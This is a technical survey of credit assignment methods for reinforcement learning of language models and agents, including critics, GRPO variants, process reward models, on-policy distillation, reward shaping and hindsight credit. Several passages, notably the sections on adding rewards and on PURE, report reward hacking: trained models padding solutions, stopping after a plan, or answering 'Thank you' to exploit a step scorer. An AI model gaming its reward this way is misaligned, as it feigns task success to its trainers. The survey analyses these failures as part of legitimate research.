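In *VinePPO* (2024, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues measured how well critics estimate the value of a half-finished solution. They trained two models, DeepSeekMath with 7 billion parameters and RhoMath with 1.1 billion, on MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To find the true value of a half-finished solution, they had the model complete it 256 times and counted the successes.

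A critic can explain much of the variance in rewards by telling easy problems from hard ones, and still be useless for telling a good step from a bad one. These critics explained 70% to 90% of the variance, which is good by the usual measure. But for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, the critic's estimates started out poor, and by the end of training only 65% of them were within 0.05 of the true value. It often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to promising ones, and its errors grew towards the end of a solution. For most of the training, it picked the best of five next steps sampled from the same point about as often as chance would.

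VinePPO replaces the critic with restarts. It estimates the value at each step as the share of nine fresh continuations that succeed. The difference between one estimate and the next is the step's credit, which goes to all its tokens. Between 70% and 90% of these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, but this makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest results that nine continuations can give are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. Many of the accurate estimates must therefore have come from positions where success or failure was already nearly certain. The ranking test is better evidence, and VinePPO also did better there, identifying the best of the five steps much more reliably than the critic.

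The better estimates made the trained models more accurate. VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and three other methods on both benchmarks with both models, by a wider margin on the harder MATH problems. Each round of training took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. But VinePPO needed far fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times faster overall with the larger model and 3.0 times faster with the smaller. With RhoMath on MATH, accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine.

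The comparison is only limited evidence against critics in general. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched for PPO's best λ between 0.95 and 1 and found that 1 worked best. At that setting, PPO uses the critic only as a baseline, not to divide the score among steps. The experiment therefore shows that good step credits work better than a single outcome score with a good baseline, at least on solutions of up to 1,024 tokens.

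Scoring steps by sampling continuations takes a lot of compute for longer solutions. If the continuations average half the length of the solution, sampling nine from each of 10 steps takes 45 times as many tokens as the solution itself, and with 100 steps it takes 450 times as many. One way to avoid this is to train a separate model, called a process reward model, to score steps.

### Credit that nobody intended

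GRPO was meant to give all tokens of a response equal credit, but in its original formula the amount each token gets also depends on the response's length, because the formula averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over the responses. In a group of eight attempts with two successes, each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If one failed attempt has 500 tokens and another has 5,000, each token gets about −0.0012 in the first and −0.00012 in the second, a tenth of the penalty for an equally wrong answer. Among correct answers, each token of a shorter one gets more credit.

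Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed this out and proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum allowed length, instead of each response's own length, and drops the division by the group's standard deviation. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, responses grew longer under both methods as rewards improved, but under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers on five benchmarks much shorter without hurting accuracy.

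Dividing by response length may be part of the reason that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training. Many people had taken this growth as a sign that the model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations of PPO that they inspected, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division does no harm.

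The standard deviation, σ, is a more debatable case. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass-or-fail rewards GRPO's update from one group is

σ × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

where a "direction" is the gradient that makes an attempt more likely. Without the division, σ² replaces σ. In a group of eight this gives:

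| Successes | Advantage of each success in GRPO | Size of update with division (σ) | Without division (σ²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even with the division, a group with one success produces a smaller update than an evenly split group, if the contrast between successes and failures is equally large in both. The division raises the smaller update from 44% to 66% of the even group's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the division makes GRPO respond most strongly to problems that are almost decided. This is true of single attempts, since the lone success has the largest advantage, but not of the group as a whole.

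In very large groups, the division amounts to maximizing 2 arcsin √p instead of the pass rate p. The slope of that function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at a pass rate of 1% and exactly 2 at 50%, so a gain of one percentage point counts about five times as much on a very hard problem as on a medium one. Liu and colleagues call this a bias, and it is one if the aim is the highest average pass rate. A trainer who cares most about problems the model can barely solve might want it. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, GRPO improved performance on the hardest ones, while the version without the division stalled on them. The same weighting also favors problems the model nearly always solves, which seems less useful.

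The estimates are still biased without the division. On a hard problem, only groups with at least one success contribute to the update. In a group of eight, the mean is then at least 0.125 even if the true pass rate is 1%, so the advantage of a success is underestimated. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

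### Why critics went away and some came back

ChatGPT's training is widely believed to have used a variant of PPO, and many early projects copied it. Lambert traces the move away from critics to several projects that got good results without one, which saved memory and made the advantages simpler to compute. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic for a 7-billion-parameter model at 112 gigabytes, including what its optimizer stores. After DeepSeek-R1's success with GRPO in January 2025, there seemed little reason to use that much memory on a network that ranked steps with close to chance accuracy. A group of attempts at the same math problem provided a decent baseline, and generating them took little compute.

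Long agent tasks weakened this case. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model for long coding and agent tasks. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* that the model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active at a time, and can handle a million tokens of context. Earlier GLM models were trained with GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the team switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2 because it had to split the longest attempts into pieces that it could not easily average.

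Compaction splits an attempt into pieces. When an agent's context fills up, the model writes a summary and continues from that. *CompactionRL* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning with this procedure, notes that two attempts at the same task can then differ in the number and length of their pieces. A group average doesn't account for where each piece began, whereas a critic can estimate a value from any starting point. Compaction also brings back the length problem in a new form, because averaging by piece would give more weight to attempts with more pieces, even if their rewards were the same.

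A second reason to use a critic was to avoid waiting for slow attempts. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind GLM-5.2's agent training. GRPO can't compute any advantage until the slowest attempt in the group has finished. If some attempts take minutes and others hours, the finished ones grow stale as the policy is updated. With a critic, one attempt per task is enough, and it can be used for training as soon as it ends. Some settings provide only one attempt anyway, because a user who asks an agent for a piece of work usually wants it done once.

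Getting the critic to work took several changes. Hou and colleagues trained it on much more data before reinforcement learning began and updated it twice for every update of the policy. They froze its attention layers, the parts that relate tokens to one another, because these made its training unstable. Text that comes back from tools is not the model's choice, so they linked the value at the end of each action directly to the value at the start of the next one. They also let λ depend on length:

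λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 × length)

With this rule, the error at the last token reaches the first with a weight of about 0.51, however long the attempt is.

They tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 rounds, so the fairer comparison is with a version of GRPO that used their stricter rule for discarding stale tokens. The critic-based method beat that version by about 4 points on each of four mathematics benchmarks in which the model could run Python code. On SWE-bench Verified, the critic-based method scored 29.8% and the GRPO version 27.0%, starting from 23.0%. The gap opened only after about 400 rounds.

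Better credit for individual steps may explain only part of this. The critic-based runs used 128 different problems in each batch, while the GRPO runs used 16 problems with eight attempts each. The critic-based runs also trained on attempts from more recent versions of the model. The experiments do show that a critic matters when there is only one attempt per problem. When Hou and colleagues instead used the average of each problem's last eight rewards as the baseline, the score on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 97.3% to 79.8%. Their direct evidence for the critic's quality is that it explained more of the variance in rewards, but VinePPO's critics also did well on that measure.

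*Li²SAO* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects. It reproduced the method without the compute-intensive early training of the critic, and performance lagged at first because the critic was still inaccurate. It fixed this by starting with groups of attempts and switching to single attempts once the critic had become more accurate. After the switch, the critic assigned useful credit along long sequences of tool calls, but on single responses it gained little over one baseline for the whole response.

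This is consistent with noise growing with length, and other developers have made similar choices for long tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter agent model, describes a final training stage with a critic and compaction, and SemiAnalysis lists the method among the techniques of GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. But the switch is far from universal. Reflection still relied on groups of attempts when it trained Beam.

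## Scoring the steps of a response

A critic divides one final score among the steps that led to it, but a trainer can also reward each step directly. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome reward as one that is zero at every token except the last. A step-level reward, or process reward, is given at the last token of each step (a line of a derivation, for example), and the model is trained to maximize the sum of these rewards.

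### Correct, useful or expected

A step score can measure correctness (whether the step is true), progress (how much the step changes the current model's chance of success) or resemblance (how likely a better model would be to write the same step). These measures often disagree. Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, and its chance of success before the next step is 0.5.

| Next step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Would a better model write it? |
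| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on | Yes | 0.9 | Often |
| Remarks that 100 is a square number | Yes | 0.5 | Rarely |
| Gives the formula as n(n − 1)/2 | No | 0.7 | Rarely |

The remark about square numbers is correct but useless, so it gets full marks for correctness and zero for progress. The formula is wrong because it has n − 1 instead of n + 1, but it still helps if the model tends to test formulas on small cases and fix them.

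Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* shows that a token can be wrong and still resemble what a stronger model would write. In its example, a small model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic and ignored melting. A larger model that could solve the problem then scored each token by how likely it would have been to write it. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer received none because it was predictable from the preceding arithmetic.

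Whether a step makes progress also depends on which model has to finish the solution. A clever substitution that a better model might write may lower the chance of success for a model that can't carry it through.

### Scores from people, samples and trees

The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. People judged the steps of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, producing a dataset of about 800,000 labels called PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues used their process reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, a task such models still do well. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 solutions that another model had written for each MATH problem. A single solution was right 42.4%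 of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the solution with the best step scores 62.6%. The same process reward model set a record on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, but its average score was only 57.5 out of 100.

Labeling steps by hand takes skilled people a lot of time. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, labels them automatically. As Zhang describes it, the trainer samples several continuations from the end of each step and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. The label therefore measures the chance of success from that point, so even sound steps get bad labels when they follow an error that the model rarely repairs.

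As with VinePPO's restarts, the samples for one solution can take dozens of times as many tokens as the solution itself. VinePPO does this sampling throughout training, whereas Math-Shepherd does it once and then trains a network to predict the labels. A later method, OmegaPRM, reduces the sampling with a divide-and-conquer search. To find the first bad step among 16, it tests the middle, keeps the half that contains the error and repeats, which takes about four tests instead of 16. But the labels describe the model that wrote the continuations, and the policy moves away from that model as it trains. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) lists several projects that sample afresh during training instead, to limit reward hacking and to avoid retraining a process reward model.

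*SCAR* (2025) divides a response's score among its segments using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint payoff. Each segment's credit is the average amount it adds to the score over every possible order of adding the segments. Suppose segment A scores 0.2 alone, segment B scores 0.4 alone, and the two together score 1. A adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.4, and B's is 0.6. The credits always add up to the full score, and a segment that never changes the score gets no credit.

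A response with 20 segments has more than a million subsets to score, so SCAR estimates the values from a sample. Many subsets omit text that the rest depends on, such as the premises of a conclusion, and a reward model trained on complete responses may score them inaccurately.

Trees can provide step credit without extra samples. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Yao and Yu, 2026) introduced TEMPO, which forms a tree from the attempts that GRPO already samples by merging the text they share at the beginning. The value of a shared beginning is the fraction of its continuations that succeed. For the eight mice in the maze, this gives 2/8 at the entrance, 2/4 after a left turn and 0/4 after a right turn. The first left turn therefore gets 2/4 − 2/8 = +0.25, even in the two attempts that later failed.

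The maze has only four routes, but two written solutions usually diverge within a few sentences. Once an attempt is alone on its branch of the tree, there are no other outcomes to compare it with, so its remaining tokens all get the same score, as before.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation trains a model, the student, on its own attempts and uses another model, the teacher, to score every token:

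Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ) − log π_student(yₜ)

Both probabilities are conditional on the text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is −2.3. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the score is +0.47. The average score is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the two agree. Thinking Machines Lab's implementation ignores later tokens when it scores each token.

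In the more common kind of distillation, the student copies solutions that the teacher wrote. The student therefore practices only in situations the teacher gets into, and has no practice continuing after a mistake the teacher would never make. Having the teacher score the student's own attempts avoids this problem. It is also fast, because the teacher reads each attempt in one pass without writing anything, and it can score unfinished attempts.

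On-policy distillation can use much less compute than reinforcement learning, according to results from the Qwen team that Thinking Machines Lab reproduces. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 competition, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These hours do not include training the teacher, which must already be available.

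The comparison also mixes the effect of better credit assignment with that of better information, since the teacher provides information that an outcome reward can't convey. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an idea of how much this information can help. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% after training to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, without any scores for its own attempts.

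In 2026 on-policy distillation became a common way to merge specialists. Training one model on many skills in turn tends to improve one and damage another. The Chinese company Xiaomi therefore trained separate teachers for its 309-billion-parameter model MiMo-V2-Flash, most of them by reinforcement learning in a single field such as coding, search or mathematics. A single student then attempted problems from every field, and the teacher for that field scored its tokens. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the student equaled or beat the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. These four show the range:

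| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The report claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains, but on web search the student closed less than a third of the gap, and its creative writing got worse. By default, Xiaomi added an outcome advantage to the teacher's scores, which may explain why the student sometimes outperformed its teachers.

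Other developers soon adopted the method. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the models that use it. Reflection merged two experts, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for conversation and safety, into Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at each position. This removes the noise from scoring only the token that the student sampled. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the same choice for DeepSeek V4, which had more than ten teachers.

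Developers disagree about whether to keep an outcome reward at this stage. The Solar Open 2 team merged twelve specialist models without one. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that the specialists, which served as teachers, had already learned from such rewards, that one attempt per prompt is then enough, and that the student has no reward to hack. The report acknowledges that the student gives up the chance to surpass its teachers. A teacher's scores can also do harm, and Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues write in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* that it is unclear when they help.

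In these systems, token scores come after outcome rewards and do not replace them. Most of the specialists had to learn their skills by reinforcement learning before those skills could be transferred.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Rewarding intermediate steps may change which policy is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

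The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a numerical example of the problem. The agent loses one point per move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the trainer adds three points for every move towards it. A move forward therefore earns a net two points and a move back loses one. Each round trip gains one point, so moving back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal.

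The cure is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s and s′ are the states before and after the move, γ is the discount, and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The proof adds up the extra rewards over an attempt of T moves:

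Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If finished attempts have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This depends only on where the attempt began, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Summing from a state s in the middle of an attempt shows that Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so every advantage is unchanged.

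If the potential rises by three points with each position nearer the goal, the cyclist gains three points for moving forward and loses three for moving back. The round trip then loses two points overall, as it did before the trainer added anything. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse: any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy score best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

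For language models, the natural potential is the estimated chance of success. With γ = 1, the extra reward for a step equals its progress score. Correct steps that don't change the estimate earn no extra reward, no matter how many the model writes.

A reward for each correct step has no such protection. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each correct step earns 0.1. A correct five-step solution gets 1.5, while a solution with 20 correct steps and a wrong answer gets 2.0. A model's text only grows, so it can't return to an earlier state as the cyclist did, but it can pad a solution with true statements until it reaches its length limit. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-by-step feedback can produce overly long or unnecessary reasoning unless it is combined with some constraint on the whole response.

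Shapley credits also leave the goal unchanged, but for a different reason. They add up to the final score, so they change when the reward arrives but not the total reward for each attempt. A teacher's token scores do change the goal, by design, because the best policy under them is a copy of the teacher.

Progress scores are safe only if the potential drops to zero at the end. Suppose a wrong solution raises the estimated chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The progress scores add up to +0.4, and the final drop to zero subtracts 0.9. If the trainer leaves out this deduction, the model is rewarded for any wrong solution that raises the estimate.

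The guarantee that the extra rewards leave the goal unchanged also assumes that each step gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Then the extra rewards after step t add up to −Φ(sₜ), and the step's total is the final reward minus the estimated value at that point. This is the same as with a critic at λ = 1, so the potential works only as a baseline. To get finer credit, the trainer has to count only a step's own progress or discount what comes later, which carries the same risk as a low λ. The credit improves only if the scores are accurate.

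Wiewiora's proof in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* fits this reading. A learner that gets such extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets none but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. The rewards therefore give the learner a head start, which helps a good deal if it would otherwise have to learn values from scratch.

### What went wrong at DeepSeek

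*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the whole process. The DeepSeek team still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation.

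The paper argues that as responses grow longer, a partial solution predicts the result less well, because models more often revise or contradict what they wrote earlier. It makes this point about critics, but the point applies equally to step scores. In a test on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO when the critic divided some of the credit (λ = 0.95), but nearly as well when it didn't (λ = 1).

This is a report from experienced engineers, but it gives no figures for the process reward models, so readers can't tell how good the scorers were or how the team combined the scores. The paper also says that its failures do not show that the approach can't produce good reasoning models.

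### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues blame part of the trouble on adding step scores up. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest-scoring step, as people often do when they use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. An invented example shows the difference, before any baseline:

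| Step | Score | Credit by sum | Credit by worst step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restates the problem | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Outlines a plan | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Finishes the calculation | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

If the step scores are summed, the model gets its highest total, 1.5, by restating the problem, outlining a plan and stopping. In training, models rewarded with the sum also learned to think about problems without solving them, and training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80, their average on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds.

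An extra step can lower the minimum score but never raise it, so the rule removes the reward for padding but also favours solutions with very few steps. After about 270 rounds, the model trained on step scores alone began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer processes text from left to right, so it can give such an opening a high score even though no solution follows. This happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. In their main experiment, supplying the correct answers to a tenth of the problems and rewarding the model for reaching them was enough to prevent it.

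### Comparisons with outcome rewards

With step scores, Cheng and colleagues' models reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training rounds that outcome rewards needed. But each round with step scores also ran a 7-billion-parameter scorer over 512 attempts, and the scorer needed human labels. A fair test would give both methods the same compute and count the samples used for labels and the time spent on scoring. Scoring an attempt takes much less time than generating one, so much of the saving would probably remain, but the paper doesn't measure this.

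The advantage is smaller in the final scores. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the paper reports an average of 49.3% with step scores alone and 48.3% with outcome rewards alone. But the five benchmark scores it lists for the step-score model average 48.3%, so the two appear to be tied. The combination of step scores and a few known answers averaged 53.3%, but almost all of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where the combination solved 33 and the outcome-trained model solved 24. On the other two base models, the combination led by about 3 to 4 points, and the gains were spread more evenly across benchmarks. All these figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they overstate the performance of methods that later collapse.

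Implicit process rewards don't need step labels. As *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes, the trainer fits a model to judge whole responses, then uses the model's log-probabilities to score the tokens. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a published model trained this way averaged 48.9%, only slightly above their own outcome-trained model, though its training differed in other ways too.

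The evidence is better when the scores come from actual outcomes. Tran and colleagues report that TEMPO reached higher accuracy than PPO and GRPO on mathematics and medical questions in comparable running time. This is close to the right test, since the tree needs no extra attempts, but the models had only 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. VinePPO's gains, on solutions of up to 1,024 tokens, also held after counting the time spent on restarts. Both methods value a step by counting successes and failures, so the model can't raise that value by writing something that only looks good to a scorer.

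No comparison of similar quality here covers solutions tens of thousands of tokens long, where a single score is noisiest and restarts take the most compute. Zhang declines to rank methods across papers because their setups differ too much. Zhang also argues that critics, process reward models and judges remain proxies until someone checks their scores against real continuations. This check is possible even for long solutions, because researchers can restart the model from a few hundred randomly chosen steps instead of every step of every attempt.

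## Credit in tasks with many turns

An agent that searches the web or runs code is harder to restart than a model that writes a math solution, because restoring its text does not restore the files it has changed or the programs it has started. The same action can also have different results, for example when a request times out or a web page changes between visits. Because the agent sees only part of its surroundings, a search that finds nothing may look like a wasted turn even if it was the best choice at the time. Zhang notes that most credit methods don't separate bad decisions from missing information or sensible exploration. The environment usually gives a single reward at the end, for the whole attempt.

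Zhang gives these typical lengths:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000 to over 30,000 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) and WebShop (a simulated online shop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| WebArena (tasks on realistic websites) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench (real software bugs) | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |
| OSWorld (tasks on a desktop computer) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

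### The alternative matters

Credit compares an action a with an alternative a′ from the same state s, with the same policy afterwards:

credit = E[ R | s, a ] − E[ R | s, a′ ]

Suppose an agent that is fixing a bug has three options:

| Next action | How often the policy picks it | Chance of success afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs the failing test | 20% | 0.6 |
| Reads the source file | 30% | 0.5 |
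| Edits the code on a guess | 50% | 0.2 |

An action's credit depends on the alternative it is compared with. Reading the file has a credit of −0.1 compared with running the test and +0.3 compared with guessing. The policy's average chance of success is 0.37, so reading the file has a credit of +0.13 compared with an action sampled from the policy. This last value is the advantage.

The choice of alternative does less harm in training if every action in a state is compared with the same one, because the alternative's expected reward then acts as a baseline and cancels on average. It does not cancel if a method keeps only the positive credits, or if the alternative changes with the action, as when a method compares each attempt with a version that lacks the turn being credited.

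### A hidden coin

Even with a stated alternative, a record of past attempts may not reveal the credit. Zhang proves this with a small example. A fair coin, which the log does not record, decides the action: the agent takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. The text before the action is always the same, and every attempt succeeds. At least two different worlds would produce this log:

| Coin | Action taken | Reward observed | Reward of the other action in world A | Reward of the other action in world B |
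| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 is one point better than action 0 on heads and no different on tails, so its average effect is +1/2. In world B, it is no different on heads and one point worse on tails, so its average effect is −1/2. Both worlds produce the same logs, so we can't tell from any amount of this kind of data even whether action 1 helps or harms on average.

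The trainer could tell the two worlds apart by restoring a moment when the coin showed heads and forcing action 0, because the attempt would then fail in world A and succeed in world B. More generally, Zhang proves that running both actions from the same restored state and averaging the differences in score gives an unbiased estimate of the credit, as long as both branches use the same later policy and scoring. However, restoring an agent's environment can take seconds or minutes, and it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

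The example depends on a coin flip that influences the action but isn't recorded in the log. A model that samples its actions from the recorded text alone has no such hidden influence, because its sampling randomness is independent of anything the text omits. A single score for the whole attempt therefore still updates the model in the right direction on average, even when the agent sees little of its environment. Problems arise when the log omits something the agent used, or when a method compares actions that followed different histories.

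### Comparing actions from the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same states, even when the environment is never restored to an earlier state. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced GiGPO, which uses these repeats to compare actions. GiGPO samples eight attempts at a task and computes the usual GRPO advantage for each. It then finds every state that occurred more than once, within one attempt or across several, and groups the actions that the agent took there. Each action's return is the later reward, discounted by the number of steps before it arrived. GiGPO compares the returns within each group to give each action a step advantage, which it adds to the advantage of the whole attempt.

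In an example based on one of theirs, an agent in WebShop opens the wrong item from a page of search results, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. In a second attempt, it moves from the same page to the next page of results and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9 per step and no division by the standard deviation, the credits are:

| Action on the results page | Return | Step advantage |
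| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens the right item | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Opens the wrong item | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Goes to the next page | 0 | −0.54 |

The ranking is sensible, and GRPO would have given both clicks in the first attempt the same score. But the wrong click still gets a positive score, because the agent recovered and only the discount reduces the click's credit for the extra steps.

The three actions were also taken after different histories, even though they were taken on the same page. An agent that returns to the page after rejecting an item has more information than one that sees the page for the first time. If this information affects both what the agent clicks and whether it succeeds, it distorts the comparison as the hidden coin does.

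With a 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO beat GRPO by about 13 points on ALFWorld and by 7 to 9 points on WebShop, averaged over three random seeds. GiGPO's extra calculations added about half a second to a six-minute training round.

The method depends on how often states repeat. When Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred at least twice. Early in training, many of the repeats came from loops and invalid actions. By the end, most states occurred six to eight times, because all eight attempts followed much the same route. If the attempts also take the same actions in those states, the method has few differences to compare.

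GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states count as the same. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) writes this rule as a function that takes two states and returns 1 or 0. If no states match, GiGPO becomes GRPO.

### Judging in hindsight

A different way to find the decisive actions is to look back from a success. By Bayes' rule,

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Q(s, a) / V(s)

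An action helps if it is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts from the same state. In the maze, half of all mice turn left at the entrance, but every mouse that finds food has done so. The left turn is therefore twice as common among successful mice as among all mice. This ratio equals the chance of success after the turn, 1/2, divided by the chance before it, 1/4.

According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the classical version of this idea, from 2019, trains an extra model to estimate the numerator. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model instead. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action it took. This step takes only 8.3% of the training time because the model processes the existing attempt without generating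 new text. HCAPO multiplies the discounted reward by the resulting ratio, normalizes the product across the group and adds it to GRPO's advantage. In successful attempts, it replaces negative corrections with zero.

The weak point of HCAPO's ratio is its denominator. Tan and colleagues consider the original probability of an action intractable when actions are free text, so they divide by the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the attempt. This can reverse the ranking of actions, because a predictable action can get a high ratio even if the outcome didn't make it more likely. Suppose closing a drawer had a probability of 0.95 both before and after the model was shown the outcome, while the probability of going to the fridge rose from 0.2 to 0.6. The true ratios are 1 for the drawer and 3 for the fridge. If these are the only two actions, HCAPO's ratios (before it limits extreme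 values) are 1.23 and 0.77.

It still trained better agents than GRPO did. These are the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with a critic | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without the division | 90.2% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

HCAPO's small lead over the first version of GiGPO is well within the variation between seeds. The second version of GiGPO, which the HCAPO paper leaves out, did better than HCAPO on WebShop. An optional step that spreads credit over neighboring actions raised HCAPO's ALFWorld score to 96.9%. Tan and colleagues copied the other methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning them, so differences in setup may also have affected the comparison.

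### Testing the segment that a judge picks

Restarting from every turn of every attempt would take far too much compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, September 2026) proposes restarting only around one promising segment. The method, ProVer, applies to groups in which one to three of eight attempts succeeded. A separate language model compares the shortest successful attempt with the failures and picks up to four consecutive turns that may have made the difference. The trainer then restores the environment just before and just after this segment and runs eight new attempts from each point. If the success rate is higher from the later point, the difference becomes a bonus for the tokens in the segment.

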